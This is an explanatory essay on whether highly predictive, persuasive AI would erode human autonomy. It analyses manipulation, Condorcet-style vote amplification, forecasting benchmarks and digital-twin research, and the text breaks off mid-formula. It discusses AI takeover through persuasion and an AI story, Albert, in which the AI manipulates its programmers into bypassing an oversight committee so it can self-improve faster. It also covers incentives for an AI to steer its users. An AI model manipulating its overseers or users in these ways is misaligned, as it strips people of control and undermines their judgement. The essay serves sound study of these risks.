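# Human autonomy when an AI can predict and persuade people better than people can

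## What the question is and the terms it needs

Human autonomy in the presence of highly predictive and persuasive AI is a topic in the philosophy and governance of artificial intelligence. It concerns what happens to human choice when a machine can predict how people will respond to what it tells them and choose what to say accordingly. Writers disagree about whether people would still be in charge of their future in any sense worth having. They would disagree even if the machine never lied or used force, for reasons that an example without a machine can show.

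An official in a river town must decide by Friday what to do about an old road bridge. Her adviser has three reports, all accurate, and she has time to read only one. He has worked with her for twenty years and knows how she will respond to each. If he gives her the engineers' inspection, with its photographs of cracked bearings, she will close the bridge. If he gives her the ambulance service's figures on detour times, she will keep it open. If he gives her the treasurer's note on repair costs, she will order a second survey and postpone the decision until spring. He hands her the inspection. She reads it, thinks it over for a night, and closes the bridge.

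The adviser told her nothing false and didn't threaten her. She weighed real evidence and can give good reasons for closing the bridge. But he decided the outcome by choosing the report. If he had wanted the bridge open, she would have left it open and had good reasons for that too.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including modelling people. In the adviser's position, it would not need the twenty years, and it would not be limited to three reports, since it could write a new one for every reader. Parts of this skill already exist. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which the players negotiate in private. Cicero predicted what the other players intended and fitted its messages to those predictions. In 2022 it came first in an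 eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of the players was a machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken skilled human persuaders in written conversation. This is still some way from the adviser's position, because an AI can persuade better than an expert without knowing in advance which words will produce which decision.

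### Two pictures of life with a superintelligence

In *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, posted no later than April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, a user called Mahdi Complex asked what would happen to human choice in a world with an AI that can predict and persuade people better than people can. Mahdi Complex marked the post "Epistemic status: confused" and asked readers for corrections, which they supplied. The post describes two worlds in which engineers have solved *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend.

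In the world of "surrender", human control is an illusion. Building the machine is "the last truly agentic thing humans do". After that, it understands people better than they understand themselves and can steer them into choosing whatever it has arranged for them to choose. Its makers may still have given it kind aims, which may include preserving the experience of free will. The machine would then keep putting people in situations that require real deliberation and leave the hard thinking to them, although the choice and its result would be "'fake' in some sense". The official in the river town would still have her bridges to worry about, because her adviser knows she values deciding and would make sure she did, but he would always know what she was going to sign.

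In the other world, called "riding the techno-leviathan", people stay sovereign. Engineers limit the machine's power or shield human decision-making from it, and they set its aims to whatever people decide. The post lists some methods: boxing (sealing the AI off from the outside world), interpretability (reading its internal workings) and oracle AI (a system that only answers questions). In the river town, the adviser would be bound by strict rules, such as having to hand over all three reports in alphabetical order, and would then carry out whatever the official decides.

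Mahdi Complex associated surrender with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, and with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The techno-leviathan seemed to belong with "prosaic" alignment research, which works on AI of roughly the present kind, and with researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. This is one reader's impression of the field, and no commenter who held the prosaic view confirmed it. The post is more convincing on the drawbacks of each picture. Surrender means accepting some very strange conclusions about one's own life, while the techno-leviathan offers a more normal future but may be naive.

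Several readers thought the choice too narrow. One described an AI that could manipulate people but does not want to. It carries out each request in the spirit in which the person made it, and at most shows a small warning box before doing something ruinous. This AI does not fit the techno-leviathan, because nobody has impaired it, and it does not fit surrender, because the people instructing it decide without being manipulated. Mahdi Complex replied that the idea might be empty, since it is unclear what leaving people in control would mean if the AI could get them, without coercion, to ask for a universe full of paper clips. The AI would have to treat the human skull as a black box that it cannot influence. Another reader answered that an idea can be hard to specify without being incoherent, but added that an AI that believed its words had no effect on people would be deluded.

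That last exchange goes wrong partly because "control" sometimes means a power the AI has, sometimes the use of that power, and sometimes a thing that people have and might lose.

### The vocabulary, tried out on the adviser

*Influence* means affecting what someone believes, wants or does. The adviser influences the official, and so do the engineers who wrote the inspection report and the photographer who made the cracks look alarming. Influence is everywhere and is mostly harmless. Even very large influence can fail to have the intended effect. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism but instead led the American public to demand safer food.

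Sinclair lacked *control*, which is the ability to bring someone or something into whichever of its possible states one wants. The adviser has limited control over the official. She could order the bridge demolished or resign, but no report he has would lead her to do either. Some philosophers define control more strictly, but this plain sense is enough to distinguish it from influence.

A person *determines the outcome* when their choice among their own actions fixes which future comes about, no matter who carries it out. The adviser determines the outcome because which of the three futures comes about depends on which report he gives the official, even though she signs the order. This takes much less than full control, since he could not have got a demolition if he had wanted one. Foresight alone is not enough. The official's sister may predict her just as well as the adviser does, but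 the sister has no reports to hand over, so she does not determine the outcome. The worry is about someone picking what the official will do. It would remain even if, as one reader of the post objected, all choices are predetermined anyway in a deterministic universe.

*Agency* is the capacity to make choices that shape what happens. The official keeps hers, because her order closes the bridge, which would otherwise have stayed open. *Autonomy* is governing one's own life by reasons and values that are one's own, and it is less clear whether she keeps that. Her concern for safety is her own, and so is the reasoning that led from the cracks to the closure, but somebody else decided which of her concerns she would have reason to act on that week. A person can evidently have agency without autonomy. A commenter on the post imagined an AI that cares about everything, however slightly. If a sip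 of water at 10:04:22 would be a billionth of a per cent better than one three seconds later, the AI arranges for the person to drink at 10:04:22, and it manages all other events the same way. The commenter called this a total loss of human control, though not necessarily of human agency. People in that world would still make choices, and those choices would still have effects.

*Persuasion* is changing someone's mind or behaviour through communication, by fair or unfair means. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion slightly more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. They deliberately leave out intent because of a case from 2022, when Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. While talking with LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient, although Google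 had not meant it to convince anyone of that. A definition that required intent would either exclude this case or require us to determine what a language model intends, which nobody is in a good position to do.

*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, though people dispute the exact definition. The adviser's case shows why. He relied on the official to read the inspection properly and draw the sensible conclusion, so he did not bypass her judgement. But he knew how to use her judgement to get the decision he wanted, and many people would feel handled if they learned of it. One reader of the LessWrong post took manipulation to mean tricking people into choices against their own interest, which a well-meaning AI would seldom have reason to do. By that definition, the adviser did not manipulate the official if closing the bridge was right, whereas under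 the working definition his good intentions are irrelevant. An engineer who wants to build an AI that never manipulates anyone has to know which definition to use.

### Could it, would it, and would that be bad

With these terms distinguished, we can ask separately whether a superintelligence could settle humanity's future by choosing what to say and do, whether it would, and whether anything would be wrong with that if its aims were good. The post and its comments switch between these questions, often within a sentence, and much of the disagreement is between people answering different ones.

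The surrender picture assumes the "could", since its AI "can bring about whatever outcome it wants". One commenter doubted this on grounds of chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. On this view, a superintelligence might manage politics fairly well but still face some coordination problems that no finite intelligence could solve. In another LessWrong discussion, *How could humans dominate over a super intelligent AI*, a participant pointed out that geniuses pay their taxes and follow laws that merely competent people make and enforce. The participant made the point tentatively, adding that nobody knows whether the same holds for larger gaps in reasoning power, or whether threats that work on clever humans would work on an AI at all. The point also concerns general intelligence rather than skill at predicting and persuading people. The adviser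 in the river town has that skill without being a genius, because he knows one person very well and chooses what she reads.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that argues from historical analogies, holds that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take over institutions and resources, after which the weaker party "effectively loses all agency". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the boldest version of this view, held by those who fear superintelligence most, that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Out-persuading experts in a written conversation is evidence that machines are good at persuasion, but it is weak evidence that they could take over a human mind.

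Whether an AI would use such a power depends on what it wants and how specific its preferences are. The commenter with the glass of water described this as a matter of slack. An AI with no slack ranks every possible state of the world and pushes for the best one, down to the smallest detail. An AI with a lot of slack may know exactly what a person is about to decide and not interfere. The extreme case is an oracle, which has no preferences about the world beyond its narrow task. Another reader suggested that a friendly AI might limit its own ability to predict people, out of respect for their dislike of feeling predetermined. But there is a standard argument that control over events is useful for almost any goal, so an AI would tend to seize it unless its makers had specifically given it the aim of leaving people in charge. If so, they would have to build in slack deliberately.

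The last of the three questions divides people even when they agree on the other two. One reader asked why anyone would want to control a superintelligence that already shares our values. Another preferred a friendly AI to a group of corrupt or biased officials for making the large decisions, since ordinary people would not be deciding in either case. Mahdi Complex insisted in the thread that the surrender picture was not supposed to sound bad, and went further in a comment on another forum. *All of Mahdi Complex's Comments + Replies* describes the goal of alignment as finding "a benevolent God in mind design space", to which people would gladly give up sovereignty, and explicitly states that the techno-leviathan is not the goal.

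The argument about officials has some force, since most people already have little say in large decisions and it would be odd to mourn control they never had. But they can vote an official out, and they can learn that he was wrong from sources he does not choose. An older objection is to *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not it is used. Anyone who takes that objection seriously will mind that the AI "could" interfere at all, and slack will not comfort them much. The question also assumes that the AI's aims are good. People would have to establish this with the same judgement that the AI can steer, and an AI with bad aims would have every reason to seem benevolent.

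### Why this counts as a catastrophic risk

If an AI has bad aims, persuasion gives it another way to cause a disaster that people have long feared. It does not need force if it can persuade people to give it money, access and authority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought which holds that an uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly end human civilisation, and that nobody could regain control or change the AI's goals once it was switched on. One form the danger might take is manipulation that reliably overrides human judgement and leaves people as "passive consumers of culture" who no longer help to make it.

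That second outcome is unusual for a catastrophe because it needs no deaths and no visible seizure of power. Societies recover from most mistakes because somebody notices them, but the official in the river town has nothing to notice. Each report she receives is true, and each decision follows sensibly from it. If she reviewed ten years of her decisions, she would find good reasons for all of them. Elections, courts and newspapers are supposed to catch what one official misses, but voters, judges and editors also rely on reports, so they may miss it too.

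Burtell and Woodside warn that highly persuasive AI could contribute to "a loss of human control of our own future", and they identify scale as one of the new factors. A human campaign persuades some people, who persuade others. An AI system in private conversation with millions could change all their minds at once, using arguments tailored to each person, and political institutions may not be ready for that. Polls would show such a sudden change, but a slow drift, in which everyone has separate and plausible reasons for changing their mind, would look the same as ordinary public deliberation.

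The concern also applies to AI advisers that are not superintelligences with plans of their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that influence could concentrate among actors who are already powerful, and that those who build the systems could gain leverage over everyone who uses them. In its experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. If audiences cannot tell which models are accurate, the truthfulness of the persuasion will depend mainly on the people who train and deploy them.

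## The argument that foresight and influence together settle the outcome

The adviser in the river town knew how the official would respond to each report, and he chose which one she read. Whether those two facts are enough to say that he settled her decision is a matter of dispute. Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, argued on LessWrong that a person's decisions stay her own however well a machine predicts them. One commenter replied that someone who can predict how an outcome depends on its inputs, invert the prediction and choose some of the inputs can determine the outcome, and that the rest is a question of what language to use. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

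1. What a person does is a function of the inputs that reach her, such as what she reads, who tells her things and when.
2. The AI can predict what she will do for each set of inputs that it might supply.
3. The AI can search this function backwards, starting from an action that it wants and finding inputs that lead to it.
4. The AI can supply those inputs.
5. Therefore the AI can select her action, within the limits of what those inputs can bring about.

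The commenter compared this to boiling water. Someone who lights a gas stove under a kettle doesn't know every process in the water or direct the individual exchanges of heat, but they clearly control whether it boils. The comparison shows that someone can control a result without controlling the steps that lead to it. It is less helpful as a guide to people, because a flame will boil any water, whereas the report that led this official to close the bridge might lead her successor to keep it open. The control that the argument describes therefore requires far more prediction than boiling water does.

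The premise that action is a function of inputs looks like determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, but the argument is compatible with free will. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that human choices are undetermined and that God still governs the world through them, by knowing what each person would freely do in each situation and deciding which situations to bring about. Philosophers call such knowledge middle knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Middle Knowledge* sets out objections to the idea, including doubts about whether there are any such truths for God to know. An AI can work with less knowledge than Molina's God has. If a message only makes an action more or less likely, the function can return a probability, and the AI can pick the message that makes the intended outcome most likely.

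An AI can search backwards by simply guessing and checking. Douglas Reay's *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* describes Albert, a young AI that wants its programmers to let it improve itself faster. While they are out, Albert prepares a neutral set of slides and tests it on its model of the programmers, which predicts that they would follow the agreed procedure and consult an oversight committee. Albert then writes another set that echoes horror films they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the model predicts that they will agree at once.

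A person who knows what someone expects of her can do the opposite, but Albert's programmers never see the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites a 1954 distinction by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can change events. The official can defy the prediction that she will close the bridge only if somebody tells her about it. Another commenter on Nesov's post considered a machine that does show people its proof of what they will do. The commenter argued that the proof is only one input and isn't guaranteed to produce the predicted action regardless of the others, so the AI would have to arrange those as well.

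### Four messages and a vote

Suppose a council member must approve or reject a new bridge, and an AI can send her one of four true messages. They would lead her to approve with probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, so the choice of message can change the chance of approval by up to 40 percentage points. Choosing a message at random would give a 50% chance of approval, and choosing the best one raises that by 20 points. But the AI has not determined what she will do, because even the best message leaves a 30% chance that she rejects the bridge.

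It can do much better with a group. Take a council of 101 members who vote independently and decide by majority, and suppose that the AI has only the two middle messages to choose from. If each member approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least 51 of them do is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}.$$

The chance of passage is about 0.16 when *p* is 0.45 and about 0.84 when *p* is 0.55, so a ten-point shift in each member's probability shifts the chance of passage by nearly 70 points. With 1,001 members, the same shift raises the chance of passage from less than 0.001 to more than 0.999. The effect is larger because the expected number of extra votes grows in proportion to the size of the council, from 10 to 100, while the standard deviation of the vote count grows only with the square root of that size, from about 5 votes to about 16.

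The argument uses the mathematics of Condorcet's jury theorem, which people usually cite in favor of democracy. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) explains that even voters with very poor independent signals will probably reach the correct decision if there are enough of them. The theorem holds equally well if voters lean towards the decision the AI prefers instead of the correct one. The AI can therefore be almost certain how a parliament will vote even when its forecast for each member is barely better than a coin toss, so proving that one member is unpredictable does not prove that the parliament's decision is.

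Real votes are seldom independent, and this matters a great deal. Häggström and colleagues give the extreme case, in which everyone votes the same way. The chance of passage is then simply *p*, however many people vote. For cases in between, Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model with an opinion leader, whom each member copies with some fixed probability and otherwise ignores. If the leader is as likely to approve as everybody else, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of copying. Putting the council into this model gives these chances of passage as *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55:

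| Probability of copying the leader | Correlation between two votes | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 to 0.84 | below 0.001 to above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.09 would be hard to notice in a real council, but it removes nearly all the amplification. By Karge's formula, the correlation must stay below about 0.008 for members who lean ten points towards one side to approach certainty as their numbers grow.

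The figures in the table depend on the model, though. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that votes with the same individual probabilities and the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majorities. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) uses a model with no single leader, in which the share of people inclined to vote yes follows a beta distribution. With a correlation of about 0.05, a very large council would pass the proposal with a probability of 0.32 or 0.68 in that model, depending on the message, compared with 0.45 or 0.55 in the opinion-leader model.

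Correlation also gives the AI an easier way to win. Suppose that the members copy their leader three times in ten and otherwise approve with probability 0.45. If the AI ignores all 101 members and sends the leader the best of the four messages instead of the worst, the chance of passage rises from 0.30 to 0.69. So nudging every member works less well on a council that follows a leader, but the AI can get most of the effect by predicting only the leader.

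### Silence as a choice among futures

According to the argument from omission, an AI that worries about having such power can't escape it by saying nothing. The official's adviser knows that she will leave the bridge open if she has no report by Friday. If he goes home early without writing one, he brings about an open bridge just as surely as if he had given her the ambulance figures. In the council example, silence is a fifth message with its own probability. Once an AI can foresee the result of each thing it might do, it is also choosing a result when it does nothing. Some people go further and say that anyone who can reliably predict a person's response to every possible remark cannot avoid manipulating that person.

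The argument is right that silence can determine the outcome, but this alone does not show that the AI has *selected* that future. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that separates the two. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway. He only foresees the loss of the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

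The adviser gave the official the engineers' inspection because he wanted the bridge closed. He would have been equally happy to give her the treasurer's note if it had been certain to close the bridge, so he intended the closure. A second adviser always hands over whichever report comes first alphabetically. He gives her the ambulance figures, knowing that she will keep the bridge open. He would not switch to the inspection even if it were also certain to keep the bridge open, because he chooses alphabetically. Both advisers foresee and determine the result, but the bridge's fate depends on what the adviser wants only in the first case.

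The same goes for silence. An AI that stays silent has selected the result if it does so because silence leads to the outcome it wants, but not if it does so because nobody asked it anything. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart, but an experimenter could by changing what silence leads to and checking whether the AI starts to talk. Ward and colleagues proved that this kind of test recovers an agent's intentions if the agent adapts optimally to every such change, a condition that real systems meet only roughly.

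Rules don't fully avoid the problem either, because somebody has to choose them. If an AI recommends alphabetical order because it foresees the decisions this will produce in ten thousand town halls, it has selected all those decisions at once.

A lack of intention does not excuse everything either. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, so Bob could not easily excuse what happened to Alice's car by calling it a side effect. Silence can also be the worse option. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) considers a child in a building where staying means certain death and a fall leaves some chance of survival. An agent that minimises the chance of death has to throw the child out. An AI could avoid such dilemmas by not looking ahead, and one reader of Albert's story thought that a friendly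 AI should never simulate how it might manipulate its programmers. Another replied that the AI could not then know whether the results were worth it.

### What the conclusion needs

An AI can settle what people do only if it prefers one outcome to another and its predictions are accurate. Its messages must be able to produce the outcome it prefers, and it must be able to find the right message. No rival can be doing the same thing for a different outcome. Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and the argument weakens differently depending on which one fails.

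The argument doesn't require any particular score in studies of how well machines predict people. Accuracy matters here only because it helps the AI tell a good message from a bad one. With the four messages above, an AI that cannot rank them at all gets approval 50% of the time, and one that ranks them perfectly gets it 70% of the time. An AI that finds the best message on half of its attempts and otherwise picks at random gets approval 60% of the time. That rate is modest with one person, but it would win a majority on a council of 101 members who decide independently about 98% of the time.

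Chaos also limits prediction in ways that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on chaos and superintelligence, traces these limits to uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which can make forecasts of large-scale motion unreliable surprisingly soon. This is a serious obstacle for an AI trying to determine the distant future with a single remark, but a smaller one for an AI that stays in the conversation, because it can see what people did after each message before choosing the next. Some outcomes are also predictable despite chaos in the details. We can predict that water in a heated kettle will boil, even though its molecules move chaotically.

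Perfect prediction gives an AI no influence if every message has the same effect, and even the adviser had no report that would get the bridge demolished. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence of this limit, from a simple version of the whole procedure tested on people in Britain. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's belief. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the predictor rated highest. With open-source models, this selection added 2.32 percentage points to the average change in people's opinions, and it raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. With the leading commercial models of the time, it added only 0.63. Hackenburg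 and colleagues suggest that those models may write more consistent replies, which would leave the predictor less to choose from. If that is right, the limit was the range of replies rather than the accuracy of the predictor. A stronger AI that deliberately wrote twelve very different replies would not face this limit in the same form.

Finding the right message can be hard even when it exists. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied a persuader who has a stock of true facts and wants to disclose a selection that raises the listener's belief in a claim above a threshold. Wojtowicz proved that deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because each new fact can change the significance of all the others, and thirty facts allow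 more than a billion selections. This difference in difficulty between checking and finding helps explain why people accept arguments from others even when all the information is public, since following a well-chosen case takes far less work than building one.

This result offers less protection than it may seem to. It concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for instance when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader can report only the high ones. Hackenburg and colleagues got a measurable effect from a dozen tries per turn. The proof also assumes that the listener takes each fact at face value and never asks why she is hearing these facts and not others. An official who suspected her adviser of wanting the bridge closed would ask to see the other reports. He would then have to account for her suspicion when predicting how she will respond,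 and it may reduce the number of outcomes he can bring about.

An AI that can predict and influence people's decisions settles the outcome on purpose only if it prefers some outcomes to others. According to the post *Agency engineering*, Thomas Aquinas asked whether people can be free in the presence of an all-knowing God and answered that they can, mostly because God was not interested in interfering. An AI with no preference about human decisions would likewise have no interest in interfering, but its makers could give it such a preference by accident. In *User maximization* (2016), Yudkowsky warns that if the quantity an AI maximises includes something the user does, its makers have told it to optimise the user. For example, an AI that maximises the chance of carrying out its user's instructions does better if it gets her to give it easier ones. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky extends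 this warning to any AI goal whose achievement involves the AI's users or programmers.

An AI can have reason to influence a decision even if its only goal is to predict correctly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a predictor with this goal whose announcements affect what happens. It has an incentive to make predictions that bring about stable, easily predicted situations. In the example of the four messages, suppose an AI gets credit only for correctly forecasting the council member's decision. If it sends a message that leads to approval with probability 0.45 or 0.55, its forecast can be right only 55% of the time. It would be right 70% of the time if it sent the 0.30 message and forecast a rejection, or sent the 0.70 message and forecast an approval. Its credit doesn't depend on whether the town gets a bridge, but its choice between those two messages changes the chance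 of one by 40 percentage points.

The last condition is that nobody else is trying to predict and persuade the same person. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) sets up a small contest in which two AI systems write rival messages and simulated readers choose between them. Once the official has two advisers who want different things, each has to predict the other as well as her, because the best report to give her depends on what the other will tell her. If their efforts cancel out, the chance of approval may return to the 0.50 that random messages would have produced, and neither adviser determines the outcome. The official may not determine it either, because her decision may now depend on which adviser last misjudged her.

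## How well people can be predicted, and what changes when they know the prediction

The adviser in the river town had twenty years to learn how one official thinks. To do the same with a stranger, an AI would have to predict what that person would do after each message it might send. Most of the evidence concerns easier tasks. AI now forecasts public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Its predictions about individuals are much weaker, often little better than guessing what the average person would do. People may also act differently once they know someone has predicted their behavior, which can make the prediction fail or come true.

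### Forecasting events

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future in a test called ForecastBench. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a program uses public statistics to generate half of the questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events such as a human setting foot on Mars by 2030. The answers can't be in a model's training data because the events haven't happened yet.

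Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *n* questions, the average is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

ForecastBench scores forecasts by their squared error, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In autumn 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after an adjustment for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, scored 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026.

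AI systems caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between their overall scores about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

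Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were two years old. The humans had made them once, in July 2024, working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time.

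Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by running tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters who are still competing. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system in the summer 2026 round. So parity seems to hold against professionals who are still competing, at least when teams are compared.

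A different objection is that the machines may be copying the crowd. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price. 442 did significantly worse, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a price ten days older. It also includes human superforecasters, who saw the prices too. They and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, but neither clearly did.

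ForecastBench's own baseline models did much better when they were given the market price. They answered the same questions with and without it, and Dominus put the results on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have earned about 71. These were plain models without special forecasting software, and some commercial systems may be much better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories may be unrepresentative, because founders who lose money are less likely to talk about it at conferences. But public leaderboards may also miss the best systems, because a firm that can beat the market has little reason to give its forecasts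 away.

No market exists on what one official will do with one report, which matters for the question of control. An AI in the adviser's position would have no market price to use, and it would need a different kind of forecast. ForecastBench questions are mostly about what will happen, whereas the adviser needs to know what will happen *if* he hands over the inspection. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and they were preparing a better test.

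Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose officials who receive inspection reports usually close their bridges. The reports may cause the closures, or advisers may commission inspections only for bridges that are already falling apart. An adviser who hopes to close a sound bridge needs to know which explanation is right. The institute plans to study this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change only one thing and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't do this with a real town, but an AI that talks with millions of people could learn something similar by sending different messages to similar people and comparing what they do.

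### Predicting one person

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions. The questions took about two and a half hours and covered their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning skills, attitudes to money and responses to classic psychology experiments. To make a twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the model's prompt and asked the model how that person would answer a new question. The person then answered the same question, and the researchers compared the two answers.

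The usual score is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. A twin shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Researchers therefore use the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers as a ceiling, and divide the twin's accuracy by it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results for this dataset as 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the ceiling. These figures imply that people reproduce their own answers with about 82% accuracy. An earlier project, which built twins of about a thousand people from two-hour interviews, reported a similar share of the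 ceiling.

A twin gets almost nine tenths of the way to the person's own consistency, but much of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the person. When most people choose 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 4 will score well on nearly everybody. To check for this, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They compared full twins with models that knew only 14 demographic facts about the person, models that knew nothing about the person, and random answers.

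| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hours of questions improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, which chance could explain. The correlations are more informative, because they measure whether the twin of someone with unusually strong views also has unusually strong views. The correlations rose with more personal information, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people.

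Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Shuffling the twins among the people they model would leave the group average unchanged, so matching the average doesn't show that each twin resembles its own person. Newer models and richer information helped on some measures, but not reliably.

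Writing samples don't seem to solve the problem either. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's social-media posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the author would. The models did best on people who scored near the middle of each trait. They often predicted scores near the middle for people with very high or very low scores too, and more text didn't consistently reduce the errors. This is weaker evidence about current AI, because the models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are old.

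Most of this research also gives the model survey answers rather than a record of decisions. The adviser has watched the official make hundreds of decisions under pressure, and an AI assistant that someone uses every day could collect a similar record. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on people's observed behaviour improved predictions of what they did next. The accuracy of a twin made from a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI could predict someone after years of private conversations with them.

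The twins' weakness helps the official in the river town, since an AI that knows only how the average official responds may well hand her the wrong report. It helps the council of 101 independent voters less, because a slight lean in each member was enough to make the result likely. The AI needs to know only which message works better on average to find one that produces that lean. But even for averages, the twins in Peng and colleagues' study were not very exact. The mean answer of a group of twins was about as far from the truth as the mean answer of ten randomly chosen people would be.

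### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

Better models and more data should improve these predictions, but in a chaotic system improvement gets expensive very quickly, because small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that someone measures the state with an error δ. After a time *t*, the error has grown to about

$$\delta e^{\lambda t},$$

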